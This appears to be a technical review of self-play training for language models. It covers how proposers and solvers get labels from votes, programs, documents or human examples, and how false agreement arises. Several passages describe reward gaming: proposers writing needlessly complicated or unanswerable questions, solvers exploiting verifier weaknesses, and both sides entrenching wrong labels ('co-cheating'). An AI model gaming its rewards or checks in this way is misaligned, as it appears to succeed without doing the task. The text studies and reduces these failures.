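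A second program from a different model is a stronger check, though its errors may still coincide with the first one's. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers implement the same specification separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

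A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very poor program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The shared mistake was harder to remove, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested such votes in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped even more on inputs at the edge of a problem's limits, and the misreading of "at most" is an error of this kind.

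Even the original model in the self-play experiment sometimes made one of the planted errors, counting positions from zero on 5% to 8% of the "k-th smallest" tasks in the runs with many planted examples and on 26% to 34% in the other runs. Chauhan and colleagues did not test an answer key from another model family. How well one would work depends on the particular error, so a developer would have to measure it.

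### Computing answers from a description of an image

Self-play on images has a similar weak point, because a program can't compute an answer from a photograph or chart until a model has turned the image into data. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes VQS, a system for self-play on images that uses Qwen models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model first writes a structured description of an image, such as a table of a chart's values. Human-written programs then generate a question from the description and compute its answer.

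One human-written program produces both the question and its answer, so the model has little chance to misread its own question. The model only rephrases the question, and the meaning stayed the same in at least 99% of the cases checked. When the model wrote both the questions and the programs, only 85.3% of the questions matched their programs.

Errors in the description still reach the answer. One question was to find the sum of the three highest values in a chart. The model's description gave 4.8 for each of three years, and the program correctly added them to get 14.4. But the chart showed values between 5.4 and 5.5 for those years, and higher values in later years, which the description left out.

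VQS discarded this question because it checks each fact that a program uses. The model looks at the image again and confirms or rejects one short claim at a time. It also learns to write better descriptions by training on those with the largest share of confirmed facts. Human raters compared the resulting labels with two alternatives on 500 questions:

| Source of the label | Correct labels | Questions kept |
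|---|---|---|
| Programs and checked descriptions | 94.4% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 92.0% |
| Model as judge | 82.2% | 90.8% |

VQS discards more questions, which probably accounts for some of its advantage. Other results show that accurate descriptions also matter. Without training on better descriptions, 13.2% of the computed answers were wrong, and the 2-billion-parameter solver's average score fell from 59.2 before self-play to 58.0. The solver reached 62.4 with the full system and 60.9 without the check on individual facts.

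The checker has the same weights as the model that wrote the description, so the two may make the same errors. Heakl and colleagues altered 247 facts to make them false, and the checker rejected 244, so it doesn't approve everything. But deliberate alterations may be easier to spot than the model's natural mistakes, so the researchers also had four other models review the claims that the checker had accepted. At least two of the four rejected 26.7% of the claims about arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of those about chart values, but none about whether an object was present. Because these models can be wrong too, the figures indicate where errors are likely but don't establish how many there are.

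*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that on questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise finds that a verifier accepts more wrong answers when its own solutions resemble the solver's. In the VQS comparison, however, a small checker from another model family wrongly accepted 5.7% of the altered facts, compared with 1.2% for the checker that shared its weights with the model that wrote the descriptions.

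## What do source documents add that the model's own samples cannot?

Running a program can determine the result of a calculation, but not when a bridge opened or which enzyme breaks down lactose. Several self-play systems take such answers from documents. The proposer uses a document to write a question and its answer, and the solver usually has to answer without seeing the document. The proposer then has information that the solver lacks, even if both roles share the same weights. This difference is called *information asymmetry*.

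### A label from outside the solver's samples

A majority vote can only reward the answer the solver already gives most often. With a label from a document, training can make a correct answer more likely even if it appears in just one sample out of ten. The solver must still produce the right answer some of the time, as with Python's answer keys.

It also matters which questions get the wrong labels. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that work with images, measures this by comparing the share of wrong labels on questions the model gets wrong with the share on questions it gets right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and two labelling methods each make 20 errors, so both are 80% accurate. If all 20 errors fall on those 40 questions, as they tend to with voting, the difference is 50 percentage points, and only 20 of the 40 questions get correct labels. If the errors are spread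 evenly across all 100 questions, the difference is zero, and 32 of the 40 get correct labels.

A label from a document is reliable only if the document is right, the answer follows from it, and the question makes sense without it. Suppose a passage gives a town's population as 4,200 in 1900 and 6,300 in 1950, and the proposer asks by what percentage it grew. The answer is 50%. The label would be wrong if the passage contained a misprint, or if the proposer divided the increase by the later figure, which gives 33%. If the question leaves out both the figures and the town's name, the solver can only guess.

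The proposer can avoid some of these problems by putting both figures in the question, so that the label no longer depends on the passage being accurate. The label then depends entirely on the proposer's arithmetic, which the document can't correct.

### How SPICE turns documents into problems

SPICE, which Liu and colleagues developed at Meta, draws on 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half on general subjects. One model both proposes and answers the questions. As proposer, it reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or one whose answer is a whole number, a formula or a short phrase. A simple rule can compare such answers with the label, so training needs no judge.

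The solver answers each question eight times and earns 1 for every match. If *p* is the share of answers that match, the proposer's reward is:

reward = exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

The reward is 1 if four of the eight answers match, 0.82 if two or six do, 0.37 if one or seven do, and 0.04 if none or all do. The proposer loses 0.1 for a badly formatted question.

One example shows how the questions change during training. From a passage about the scale of the solar system, the proposer at step 50 generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. At step 480, it generated one about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and the solver had to calculate the distance to the star from the two diameters and the distance to the moon. The calculation gives about 149.7 million kilometres, and the label is the nearest option, 149.6 million.

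That label is right, but SPICE has no step that would catch a wrong one. It counts any correctly formatted question as valid. The prompt tells the proposer to avoid facts stated in a single place and to prefer answers that take several steps to reach, so many labels depend on the proposer's reasoning as well as the text. Liu and colleagues argue that the documents ensure factual accuracy, but they report no audit of the labels. When they tested a fixed solver on questions from successively later versions of the proposer, the share of its answers that matched the labels fell from 55% to 35%. They attribute the fall to harder questions, but more wrong labels would also lower the share.

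### What the documents contributed

The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. In the "larger proposer" runs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote questions from the documents and was not trained.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
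| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the highest average for all four models. The larger proposer probably misread fewer passages than the small models did, but the solvers trained on its questions gained less. Both reading the documents accurately and adapting the questions to the solver therefore seem to matter.

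Liu and colleagues also ran SPICE on the smaller Qwen model without documents. Its score rose from 35.8 to 40.7, compared with 43.9 in the matching run with documents, so the documents accounted for about 3 of the 8 points gained. Documents supply both the answers and a variety of topics, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

The choice of documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents.

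### Does a loop without documents have to stagnate?

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play without an outside source inevitably stalls, for two reasons. Errors compound as the model trains on its own output, and the proposer can't write questions that really challenge the solver because both have the same information.

The fall in R-Zero's label accuracy and the harm done by its invalid questions are fairly good evidence that errors compound. But R-Diverse improved for five rounds with voted labels and no documents, so errors don't always stop progress that soon.

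The argument about shared knowledge is weaker. Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles and has no documents, and Python gave it correct labels but no new facts about the world. In the SPICE comparison, it was still about 5 points above the smaller Qwen model's starting score after 640 training steps.

A proposer and a solver with the same knowledge can also face tasks of unequal difficulty. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* points out that limited computing power can make a problem easier to pose and check than to solve. For example, a proposer can multiply 83 by 97 and ask for the prime factors of 8,051. The proposer knows the factors because it started with them, while the solver has to search for them.

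Bailey and colleagues instead attribute the plateau to rewards that depend only on how often the solver succeeds, because the proposer learns to exploit them by writing needlessly complicated problems. SPICE uses the same kind of reward, so documents alone don't remove that incentive.

### When a copy of the solver reads the document

DARC, the system by Fan and colleagues that trains the proposer before the solver, also takes its questions from documents. A copy of the solver reads the document and answers the question eight times, and the most common answer becomes the label if it appears at least three times. The proposer's own answer isn't used, so a mistake in it doesn't affect the label. The solver then trains on the question without the document. The copy always has the solver's current weights, so DARC still relies on a model's vote about its own questions, but the vote is based on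 answers given with the document available.

DARC raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 53.1 to 66.7 in mathematics and from 27.9 to 34.1 in general reasoning. When Fan and colleagues instead took the labels from a majority vote without the documents, the scores were 65.0 and 33.6. Letting the voters read the documents therefore added only 1.7 of the 13.6 points gained in mathematics and 0.5 of the 6.2 in general reasoning.

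The documents helped this model very little, which makes the small effect less surprising. Fan and colleagues compared its answers with and without the document on questions where the results differed. The answer with the document was better only 50.9% of the time, and only 39.2% of the time when the document was longer than 5,000 tokens. For an instruction-trained model with 7 billion parameters, the overall figure was slightly higher, at 53.9%. A model that uses documents better might produce much better labels, but these experiments don't test that.

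Some questions also have no clear answer even with the document. In one example, the passage explains that if routers choose which network traffic to monitor at random, they monitor some of it twice and miss some entirely. The question asks for the "primary reason" to balance the load among routers. The labeled answer is the option about measuring traffic efficiently across the network, but a careful reader could defend either of two other options, which name the problems of duplicated and missed traffic.

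Part of DARC's gain may come from the subject matter of the documents. When Fan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model to predict the next token of the same texts, without any questions, it scored 62.9 in mathematics and 31.3 in general reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model gained much less this way. Its mathematics score rose from 63.3 to 65.5, compared with 71.1 under DARC.

### A small amount of human data

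*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, which uses human examples instead of documents. The examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, of which R-Few uses either 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600). The proposer receives zero to five examples for each question it generates, and receiving none leaves it free to explore. The solver trains on human and generated questions that it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

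The human answers don't depend on the model's votes, but a majority vote still labels the generated questions. The human examples mainly influence what the proposer writes. R-Few's questions stayed about as long and as varied throughout training, unlike R-Zero's. Human examples from one subject also tended to help most in that subject, much as SPICE's documents did.

The next table compares the two approaches on nine benchmarks. It includes General-Reasoner, which trained on all of WebInstruct.

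| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE, original run | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| SPICE, rerun by Fan and colleagues | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| DARC | Documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
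| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

SPICE and R-Few both scored higher than R-Zero and Absolute Zero, but the evidence doesn't show which of the two is better. The R-Few paper took its SPICE scores from the original SPICE report. By those scores, SPICE is ahead of R-Few on the smaller model and behind the 5% version of R-Few on the larger one. When Fan and colleagues reran SPICE with DARC's prompts and documents, it scored lower than the 5% version on both models. The two SPICE runs differ by 1.2 and 1.5 points, about as much as SPICE and R-Few do.

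It's also unclear how much of R-Few's gain came from self-play, because neither its main comparison nor its ablations include a solver trained only on the same 2,300 or 11,600 human examples.

### Checking that the question leads to the answer

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the answer before the question, reversing the usual order. The proposer receives a known answer, such as a person's name, searches Wikipedia for related facts, and writes a question that should lead to it. A copy of the model then tries to answer the question from the documents the proposer found, without searching further. If the copy fails to recover the chosen answer, the method discards the question. Otherwise, the solver attempts the question with only a search engine, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

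This check made a large difference for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first row of the table is the average of its published benchmark scores before training.

| Training | General questions | Questions that need several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the check | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the check and four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |

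Without the check, self-play barely helped. A proposer that is rewarded when the solver fails can earn reward by writing questions that don't lead to the intended answer, and the check removes many of those questions.

The unrelated documents address another flaw. A proposer given five biographies can generate the question "Who was born earliest?", which has a clear answer among those five people but none for a solver searching all of Wikipedia. Adding other documents makes it harder for such questions to pass. However, using seven unrelated documents instead of four lowered the scores to 57.8 and 35.9.

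The check shows that the documents can lead a model to the chosen answer, but it doesn't rule out other answers. The chosen answers also came from public training sets, so people had already selected them.

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve how well its solver reads long texts, so the solver is given the documents, including some the proposer didn't read. Correct answers can be worded differently from the proposer's reference answer, so a verifier compares the two eight times, and the majority decides whether they mean the same. The solver earns a reward if either the verifier or a simple text match accepts the answer.

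Comparing an answer with a reference answer is easier than judging whether it is true, but it can't correct a wrong reference answer. SPELL also discards questions that the model can answer without the documents, whereas SPICE's prompt requires questions that make sense without them. All twelve models tested with SPELL, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, improved. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 26.7 to 40.6, about the same as when it was trained on a fixed set of questions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

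### Where documents stop helping

How often a proposer misuses its sources depends on the model and the prompt. In *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 10,000 search questions from documents. Another model, GLM-5, flagged 28.7% of them for giving away the answer or lacking support in the documents. When the prompt required the proposer to lay out a chain of evidence before writing the question, the share fell to 15.8%. It was 6.4% after self-play training with this prompt and a frozen verifier that filtered the questions. GLM-5 can make mistakes too, but the improvement was large. The proposer and solver can still come to share a misreading, as happened with Dr. Zero.

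Reading a source more accurately doesn't help if the source is wrong. Suppose an article gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. The proposer can copy the year correctly, and a second reader can find it in the article, so the label will pass every check that compares the answer with the text. Comparing the article with other sources could expose the error, unless they all copied it from the same place.

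These systems also depend on the people who choose the documents. In the SPICE experiments, that choice strongly affected what the models learned. A fixed collection can also become outdated. Tan and colleagues trained on about 15 million stored documents and acknowledge that these may not reflect the variety of the live web, although their models also improved on live-web tests.

For some tasks, no document contains the answer, either because nobody has found it, as with the proof of an open conjecture, or because there is no single correct one, as with a resignation letter. *SCOPE* (2026) extends the use of source documents to open-ended tasks by having the proposer and a judge read a document and write marking criteria based on it. The solver sees only the task and has to find the relevant information itself. These criteria can reward an answer for including the right facts, but the judge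 still has to decide how well the answer meets them.

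## Can proposer and solver still come to share wrong answers about a document?

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) has no separate step to check whether the proposer has read its source document correctly. The system trains search agents, which are models that look up information before they answer. The proposer and solver start as copies of one model, and both can search Wikipedia.

The proposer receives a document and a number of hops (facts to link). For a one-hop question, the answer is in the document. For a three-hop question, the proposer starts from something in the document and searches twice, each time building on what it has found. The answer it reaches becomes the label. The question may mention only the starting point, so the solver has to retrace the chain.

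In one example, the document is about the businessman Robert Holmes à Court, who studied at the University of Auckland and at Massey University, "where he graduated" in agricultural science in 1962. The proposer asked which university awarded that degree and gave the correct label, Massey.

The method improved Qwen2.5 models. After three rounds, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks, almost matching the 32.7% of Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-written questions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2% after two rounds but fell to 36.0% after the third. Without the starting document, the smaller model averaged 24.5% after one round instead of 30.4%.

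### Why a wrong label can earn more than a right one

The proposer earns (5 − *k*)/4 if *k* of the solver's five answers match the label, or nothing if *k* is 0 or 5. It can also earn up to 0.5 for correct formatting.

Suppose the solver answers Massey, which is correct, four times and Auckland once. If the proposer's label is Massey, four answers match and the proposer's reward is 0.25. If the proposer misreads the sentence and makes Auckland the label, only one answer matches and its reward is 1.0, because the question then looks like one the solver can barely answer. A majority vote over the same five answers would have chosen Massey.

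A wrong label earns nothing, however, if the solver never gives that answer. If each answer matches the label with probability *q*, the proposer's expected reward, apart from formatting, is:

expected reward = 1.25 × [(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁵]

This is 0.10 when *q* is 2%, 0.59 when it is 20%, and 0.25 when it is 80%. The maximum is 0.67, when *q* is about 33%.

The cycle that Chen and colleagues call "co-cheating" can begin with a chance match. Suppose the solver says Auckland 2% of the time. In most groups of five answers, none matches the wrong label, so the solver learns nothing from that label. But if one does match, the update makes Auckland more likely. If enough such updates raise its probability to 20%, a later question based on the same misreading of the document, such as one about the city where Holmes à Court graduated, earns the proposer 0.59 instead of 0.10. The proposer then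 becomes more likely to write such questions, and the solver trains on them.

The proposer's expected reward falls once more than a third of the answers match, so its reward doesn't favor complete agreement. The solver's does, because the solver is rewarded for every match. Together, the two rewards can first make a misreading more common and then entrench it.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong and ambiguous labels remain. Their prompt requires evidence for every hop, and a label the solver never matches gets no difficulty reward, but they expect these measures only to reduce the problem.

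### How much false agreement there was

To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues ran Dr. Zero for three rounds on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. At each of 129 training steps, they saved the documents, the labels and the five answers that determined the proposer's reward. The audit described earlier used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check these records and did not affect training. It left about 14% of cases unresolved because the evidence did not support a verdict.

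The table gives the five measures for the third round.

| Measure | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that were correct | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Solver's answers that were correct | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agreement: answers that matched the label | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| False agreement: answers that matched a wrong label | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Lost credit: correct answers that earned nothing because the label was wrong | 2.0% | 2.5% |

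In the first round, false agreement was only 0.4% for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger, and lost credit was more common. Over the next two rounds, agreement and false agreement rose while label accuracy stayed flat or fell. By the third round, agreement was higher than the solver's accuracy by about 4 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. Harder questions could explain a fall in accuracy, but they would not by themselves make the solver match more wrong labels.

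In the third round, most of the solvers' matches were still with correct labels, about 91% for the smaller model and 88% for the larger. The solvers matched roughly nine in ten correct labels, while the smaller model matched about a quarter of the wrong ones and the larger about a third.

False agreement didn't cause a collapse either. On a test of 1,325 questions from seven benchmarks, the smaller model's average rose from 38.4% before training to 40.0%, and the larger model's from 40.9% to 42.8%. Both improved in every round, though the gains are small enough that chance may account for part of them. If false agreement did any harm, it was that the models learned less than they could have.

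### Checking each question with six more samples

One remedy is to check each label before training on it. In *multi-sample verification*, the same model answers the proposer's question three times with the source document and three times without it. The question enters the training data only if at least two of the three answers in each group agree and both groups have the same majority answer. That answer then replaces the proposer's label.

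False agreement in the third round fell only slightly, to 5.7% for the smaller model and 7.2% for the larger. The check didn't improve the smaller model's label accuracy and raised the larger model's by only about 3 points. Benchmark averages were 0.7 and 0.8 points higher than with Dr. Zero alone.

Six samples from one model can repeat the same misreading. Suppose the model wrongly takes the sentence about Holmes à Court to mean Auckland 60% of the time and correctly takes it to mean Massey 40% of the time, whether it is given the document or finds it by searching. A majority of three answers would then be Auckland 65% of the time. The two majorities, one from each setting, would both be Auckland 42% of the time and both be Massey 12% of the time, so the check would confirm the wrong label more than three times as often as the right one.

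The check also tends to discard correct labels that the solver rarely produces, because a label can pass only if the model often reaches the same answer without the document. The solver could learn most from these labels, so discarding them loses part of what the document adds.

### Scoring with a solver that never trained on the document

Chen and colleagues got much better results by changing which solver determines the proposer's reward. Their method, *CrossFit*, divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on the questions from each. Each extra solver then scores new questions from the group it wasn't trained on. The main solver still trains on every admitted question, and the reward formula stays the same.

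Suppose the proposer again makes Auckland the label. The main solver may have learned this error from an earlier question about the same document, but the solver that now scores the question has never trained on that document's labels. If it answers Massey all five times, the proposer gets no difficulty reward. CrossFit thus removes the advantage of repeating the mistake, although it doesn't correct the label.

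The next table compares the methods after three rounds. Each cell gives the smaller model's result first. The last column is the computing time reserved for a run, in hours on one Nvidia H200 processor.

| Training | Correct labels | False agreement | Benchmark average | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38.4% / 40.9% | – |
| Dr. Zero | 74.7% / 73.7% | 6.1% / 8.8% | 40.0% / 42.8% | 379 / 476 |
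| Multi-sample verification | 74.7% / 77.0% | 5.7% / 7.2% | 40.7% / 43.6% | 719 / 903 |
| CrossFit | 81.9% / 85.1% | 3.0% / 3.7% | 48.8% / 51.2% | 650 / 854 |
| Both | 84.3% / 87.8% | 2.0% / 1.7% | 49.1% / 51.5% | 990 / 1,281 |

CrossFit at least halved false agreement because the proposer wrote fewer wrong labels and the scoring solver matched a smaller share of those that remained, about 17% instead of 24% for the smaller model and 25% instead of 34% for the larger. The audit checked the answers that determined the proposer's reward. Under CrossFit, those answers come from the extra solvers, so the audit provides little evidence of how many wrong answers the main solver still learned from the labels it trained on.

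The benchmarks do test the main solver, whose average was 8.8 points higher than with Dr. Zero for the smaller model and 8.4 points higher for the larger. The solver also beat Search-R1, trained on the same Qwen3.5 models, by 8.7 and 7.8 points. Combining CrossFit with multi-sample verification reduced false agreement further but added only 0.3 points to the benchmark average, too little to distinguish from chance.

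The size of the gain is surprising, since most of the answers agreed on in Dr. Zero were already correct. More accurate labels probably explain some of it. But a new reward also changes which questions the proposer writes, and a more useful mix of questions could have helped even if the labels were no more accurate. The cause is therefore less certain than the gain itself, which is well supported because it appeared in both models and on all seven benchmarks.

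### Why the split has to follow the documents

To separate the effect of the scoring solver from changes in the questions, Chen and colleagues saved 3,000 questions with their labels and had solvers trained on different data answer them. Nothing else changed, so any difference in false agreement had to come from what the solvers had learned.

| Training of the solver that answers the saved questions | False agreement, 4 billion | False agreement, 9 billion |
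|---|---|---|
| Main solver, trained on all questions | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Extra solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Extra solver, trained on all questions | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Extra solver, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Extra solver, split by document | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate solver made little difference if it had trained on labels from the same documents. Splitting the questions at random helped only slightly, because questions about one document then end up in both halves. If a document has five questions and each goes to a random half, then for any given question there is a 94% chance that at least one of the other four is in the opposite half. The solver that scores a question about Holmes à Court's degree may then have trained on the wrong label for a question about the city where he graduated.

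Splitting by document removed nearly all false agreement. The share of the solver's answers that were correct also rose, from 68.7% to 77.0% for the smaller model and from 71.7% to 86.8% for the larger. This is strong evidence that most of the shared errors on these questions came from training on labels for the same documents. The first-round results fit this explanation, because solvers with little training on the proposer's labels had similarly low rates of false agreement.

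In the full self-play runs, CrossFit still left rates of 3.0% and 3.7%, far higher than in the replay. This is plausibly because the replay's saved questions were fixed, while a proposer in training can adapt to the new scoring solvers. Any error those solvers share with the proposer can still earn a reward, so training will favour questions that bring out such errors.

### Errors that the split cannot remove

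CrossFit works best against mistakes specific to one document. But if the proposer calculates percentage growth by dividing by the later figure, as in the earlier example about a town's population, the mistake will appear in labels from both groups of documents. Each extra solver can learn it from its own group and repeat it when scoring the other. Two articles that copy the same wrong date cause a similar problem if they fall into different groups.

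The extra solvers also start from the same model as the proposer, so they share any misconceptions it had before self-play. As with panels of judges, using a different model would not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In an extreme case reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Wrong answers coincide more easily when there are only a few options, so overlap is probably lower on the open questions that search agents answer.

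The audit may have missed some shared errors for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra had the source document, which gave it an advantage over a solver working from memory. But if it misread a passage the same way the proposer and solver did, it would have marked their shared wrong answer correct. It could also have rejected correct labels. Chen and colleagues chose an AI auditor because people would have had to retrace long chains of evidence through specialised documents, and they do not compare its verdicts with human ones. The audit resolved about the same share of cases for every method, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the exact percentages.

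A low rate of false agreement can also be misleading if a method achieves it by rejecting difficult questions. This is unlikely to fully explain CrossFit's low rate, because its benchmark scores are higher.

CrossFit took 72% more computing time than Dr. Zero for the smaller model and 79% more for the larger. Halving the training of the extra solvers reduced these increases to 36% and 40% and left false agreement in the replay test almost unchanged. Multi-sample verification was much less effective than full CrossFit and took more computing time, about 90% more than Dr. Zero.

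### Do other search agents show the same pattern?

The frozen verifier in SearchMaster, the search system by Tan and colleagues, is a copy of the original model that never trains on the loop's labels. It therefore can't pick up new misreadings from them, though it keeps those it started with. The solver, whose attempts determine the proposer's reward, keeps training on the labels. If a wrong label passes the check, proposer and solver can still come to share that wrong answer in the way Chen and colleagues describe.

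Tan and colleagues were mainly concerned with questions that look complicated but need only one lookup. *Dr. Free* (2026) raises a related objection to Dr. Zero, that its difficulty reward may let a proposer skip searching and take the answer from the starting passage. SearchMaster instead bases the reward on the smallest number of different searches in any successful attempt, up to ten. The share of questions that required several documents rose from 24.2% with a simple prompt to 78.6% after training with the full method. But an attempt counts as successful if it matches the label, so a wrong label earns the full reward if the only attempt to match it used ten different searches.

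Despite this, a simpler version of SearchMaster, with the same checks but an ordinary reward for medium difficulty, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches, from 30.1% to 45.2%. The full system reached 60.2%. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Dr. Zero gained only 1.9 points with the same model. The two results don't necessarily conflict. SearchMaster's solver had much more to learn about searching, because it could use its search tools up to 200 times per question in training, while Dr. Zero's solver could take at most five actions. Tan and colleagues did not measure false agreement, and a large gain in search skill could hide a modest rise in shared errors.

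*Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) describes another design, which chooses the answer first, builds a traceable chain of passages that leads to it, and then has the proposer write the question. The solver is also a different kind of model from the proposer. Choosing the answer first makes a misread label less likely, but the question can still fail to lead to that answer, as in the self-play system by Lu and colleagues.

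A result in *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the case for keeping the scoring solver separate. The paper trained a model both to search and to act as a critic that suggests corrections during the search. On questions that link several Wikipedia articles, the model scored 86.6 when both abilities improved together and 83.6 when the critic stayed frozen. With the final search agent fixed, replacing the original critic with the newest one raised the share of exactly correct answers from 80.6% to 84.0%.

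The difference arises because the critic gives advice, while the reward comes from known answers to existing benchmark questions. If the critic and search agent came to share an error, the final answer would be wrong and receive no reward for correctness. In Dr. Zero, the same shared error would count as a success whenever it matched the proposer's label. Training with known answers also reduced the share of answers with at least one claim that the retrieved evidence did not support, from 29.9% before training to 17.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 12.6% with the critic. Liu and colleagues did not test a critic that learns alongside a proposer, so their results don't show whether its advice would stay reliable if the labels could be wrong.

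## Can the loop be kept sound with no outside information?

Programs, documents and human examples all bring information into the loop that the model's weights don't contain. In principle, a loop without them can't learn new facts about the world, because processing alone doesn't add that information. A model that never learned when a bridge opened can write a hundred questions about the date and vote on the answers, but the votes contain no evidence about the real date.

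Many of a solver's mistakes have other causes, however. The model may already give the right answer some of the time, and training can make it do so more often, as the experiments on majority voting showed. Or it may have all the knowledge it needs but not have drawn the conclusion. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine that 45 three-digit numbers have digits adding up to 9, but a model still has to work that out. The answer can be new and useful to a model with limited time to compute, even though it adds no information to the rules under classical information theory, which ignores the computation needed to derive it. Posing and checking a problem can also be easier than solving it, as with factoring, so the same model can do both to help train itself to solve problems better.

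He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes a search to find but only one calculation to check. They trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, using the model's own verdict on each answer as the reward. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the solver began to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, but their accuracy then recovered and true success kept rising. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model of the same size learned with only one of the two checking prompts. A closed loop can therefore make progress when checking is easy and the model can do it reliably. The puzzles came from an existing data set, so this experiment didn't test a proposer, which might write questions that are much harder to check.

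### Measuring what a model can still learn

Liu and colleagues at King's College London argue that self-play keeps working only if each round's data contain more *learnable information* than the last. Their measure is *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026. It considers every model *P* within a fixed budget of parameters and computing time, and picks the one that minimizes:

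length of *P* + average of log(1/*P*(*X*))

Here *X* is the data. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. Epiplexity is the first term for the chosen model and measures the patterns worth learning. The second term measures whatever still looks random. A thousand copies of one question have little of either, while a list of random digits has no patterns and a lot of randomness.

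Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run, because nobody can search every possible model. They add up how much better the trained model predicts each token than it did when it first saw that token. If a token takes 3 bits to encode at first and 1 bit after training, it contributes 2 bits of learnable information, and the remaining bit counts as noise.

They applied this to the programming tasks of Absolute Zero. Tasks that ask for a program contained far more learnable information than those that ask for an input or an output. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the estimates of this information fluctuated sharply instead of rising. That fits their explanation of why such loops stall, but a few small runs can't establish it.

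The measure also doesn't depend on whether the labels are true. If the labels for a set of digit questions are all based on counting strings such as 018 as three-digit numbers, they follow a consistent rule that a model can learn as easily as the right one. Liu and colleagues accept that learnable information can't replace accuracy.

### Limiting how much the model trains

Training on few problems is the simplest remedy. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeated runs. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its original state as the one trained on 32. As with the 30 AIME problems, training on a small set avoids the decline but reaches its limit early.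 A proposer that keeps writing new questions removes this protection.

*Early stopping* keeps the best model from a run that later declines. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on the other test sets. Early stopping doesn't prevent the decline, and it requires true answers to the held-out problems.

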